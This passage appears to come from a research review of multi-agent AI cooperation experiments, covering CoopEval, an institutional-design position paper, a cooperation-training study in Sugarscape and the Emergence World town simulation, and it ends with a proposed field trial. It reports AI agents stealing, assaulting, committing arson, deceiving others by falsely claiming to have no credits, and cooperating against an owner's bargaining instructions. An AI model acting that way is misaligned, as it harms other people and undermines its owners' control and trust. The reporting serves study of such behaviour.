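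CoopEval weakens Tilli's worry about agents that cooperate through incompetence, since most recent models defected when defection was in their interest and cooperated more when a mechanism changed the incentives. Other results support her. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reputation mechanisms worked better when another round was less likely, although a shorter future gives a selfish agent less reason to protect its record. In follow-up work that Tewolde describes, agents cooperated more when told they were similar to their partner, and an arbitrary similarity score had about as much effect as a meaningful one. A mechanism that works for some reason other than the incentives it creates could stop working when the agents improve.

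A third position puts rules for the whole group first. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, that well-behaved agents can still produce bad results when they share finite resources. They want researchers to evaluate a model together with the institution it works in. Tests would vary the resource, the group, the method of enforcement and the ways of repairing cooperation after it fails.

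Guzman Piedrahita and Jin also worked on CoopEval, so the two projects are hardly opposed, but a high cooperation score alone doesn't meet the position paper's standard. A ban should also be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and the aim is to sustain beneficial cooperation, not just to increase cooperation. Tewolde likewise warns that agents can cooperate in ways that harm other people, as sellers do when they fix prices. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that humans should keep legitimate authority over the group's goals and acceptable risks, but a simulation without humans can't test whether they do.

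### From one dilemma to another

Researchers can test whether results transfer between simulations before asking whether they transfer to deployment. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one dilemma and placed it in another. The first was the Red-Black Game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-14B on examples of cooperative reasoning and persuasion written by a larger model. One trained agent among four untrained ones raised cooperation from 24.8 to 62.2 percent in scenarios it had not seen in training.

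The trained model was then used in Sugarscape, where 100 agents move around a grid, gather sugar and spice, both of which they need to live, and trade in pairs. One population ran entirely on the trained model and another entirely on the original, with prompts that gave both the same selfish outlook. The trained agents completed 91.5 percent of trades, compared with 21.6 percent for the original agents, and 85 percent of them avoided starvation, compared with 13 percent.

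This is good evidence that the training changed behaviour outside the original game, but it doesn't show that one cooperative agent can make a population of 100 more cooperative. When Hsing and colleagues mixed trained altruists into a neutral population, trade among the untrained agents didn't become more successful until half the population was trained.

| Trained share of population | Trades completed between untrained agents | Same, late in the run |
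|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Even at 50 percent, the overall gain was only 3.4 percentage points. The late figures look better, but late trades may involve few survivors, since three quarters of the agents in the population with no trained members starved.

Sugarscape also resembles the training game because agents face another prisoner's dilemma when they choose whether to honour a trade they have agreed to. The researchers also tested a public goods game, where untrained agents' contributions rose from 58.5 with no trained agents to 73.4 with four. Their Sugarscape measures don't include how much sugar and spice remained on the grid, so the experiment doesn't show that the training would teach agents to conserve a shared stock.

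The trained agents kept cooperating despite a prompt that favoured exploitation. This persistence could protect a commons, but an owner who told an agent to bargain hard might see it as disobedience. The training method can also spread defection. In a group of Llama agents, one agent trained to argue for defection cut cooperation from 62 to 13 percent.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) relaxed several of the usual assumptions at once. Ten agents lived for up to 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, live news and over 120 tools, such as voting, sending messages and stealing credits. They could also write new tools and pass laws with 70 percent of the vote. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it. The rules banned violence, theft, arson and deception, but the program still allowed them.

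Four towns each ran on a single model and a fifth mixed all four. The table counts successful assaults, thefts and arson as violations.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

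Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Higher survival did not mean less crime. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports 683 crimes in the Gemini town, where nobody died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but died within about a week because they neglected their own survival. A town with little crime could still have deception. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town, more than in any other, and most involved agents asking for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

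The researchers conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the other agents around it. The strongest evidence is that Grok's violation rate was about nine tenths lower in the mixed town than in the Grok-only town. But the Grok-only town died out within four days, so its rate covers only those days. Comparing the same early days in both towns would remove this problem. The mixed town also had only three Grok agents, so they had fewer opportunities to retaliate against one another. The evidence that Claude got worse in the mixed town is much weaker, because it consists of three violations by one agent in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents.

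Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, while a third Gemini agent committed three. With so few individuals, one unusual relationship can change the result for a whole town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the broad pattern held, but they give figures for only one run of each. They used cheaper models rather than the companies' best, and they make no causal claims about the models. The researchers all work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, so independent researchers should repeat the study.

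Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* are also cautious. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University describes the platform as a stress test of what could happen, not a forecast. Adrian Kosowski of Pathway AI warns against drawing strong conclusions from single runs.

The agents' extra freedom may have mattered less than it seems. Agents across all five towns added only two tools in total, and few agents used either. The mixed town also passed a proposal to create a new agent, which the system marked as implemented, but the agent never appeared. Because only the models differed between towns, the study can't show whether the open set of actions, the live news or the lawmaking affected the outcome. Running the same models with a fixed set of laws would isolate the effect of lawmaking.

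### What field data would test transfer

None of these experiments compares a simulation's prediction with what happened to a real shared resource. Some researchers explicitly say that their simulations do not predict real outcomes, as *TradeWar* (2026) does for its simulated trade negotiations. Resources suitable for such a comparison already exist. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list open-source code, public databases and computing power, and Willis and colleagues cite a report that AI crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages, overloaded the code-hosting site SourceHut.

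An overloaded server differs somewhat from an overfished lake because it can recover as soon as the requests stop. Sharing a server tests how agents divide limited capacity, but not whether they let a stock regrow. A closer match would be a resource that overuse damages for longer, such as the time of volunteers who maintain free software and may quit if AI agents send them too many faulty contributions.

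A before-and-after comparison wouldn't be enough. Site operators tend to impose bans when traffic is unusually high, so traffic would probably fall afterwards even if the ban did nothing. A better study would recruit many similar services and assign the rules at random.

| Variable | Rules to compare | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Suspend heavy users or only warn them | Total use, and whether suspended users return under other names |
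| Observation noise | Publish exact or rounded figures for each user | False accusations, and changes in demand |
| Turn order | Serve requests as they arrive or in random order | Delays, and how often agents repeat requests |
| Starting conditions | Give new users equal or unequal quotas | Whether the gap lasts after quotas become equal |

The logs should link accounts to their owners where possible, since a suspended company may switch to another account. They should also record the model, its instructions and any human intervention. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether an agent held back because of the new rule or because its owner changed the prompt. Companies hold most of this information, so outside researchers would need access that protects users' privacy.

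All requests to one server describe the same shared resource, so the sample size is the number of services, not the number of requests. Detecting a given change in survival therefore takes as many services under each rule as it would take simulation runs.

Researchers should publish the simulation's prediction before the trial begins. They should also compare it with a simple forecast, such as that suspending heavy users will cut total use by the amount those users had been taking. That forecast will be wrong if the remaining agents take more once the heavy users are gone, or take less to avoid being suspended themselves. A simulation that predicts the direction and approximate size of that response in services it wasn't fitted to would be useful to a designer, even if its estimate of overall use is wrong.
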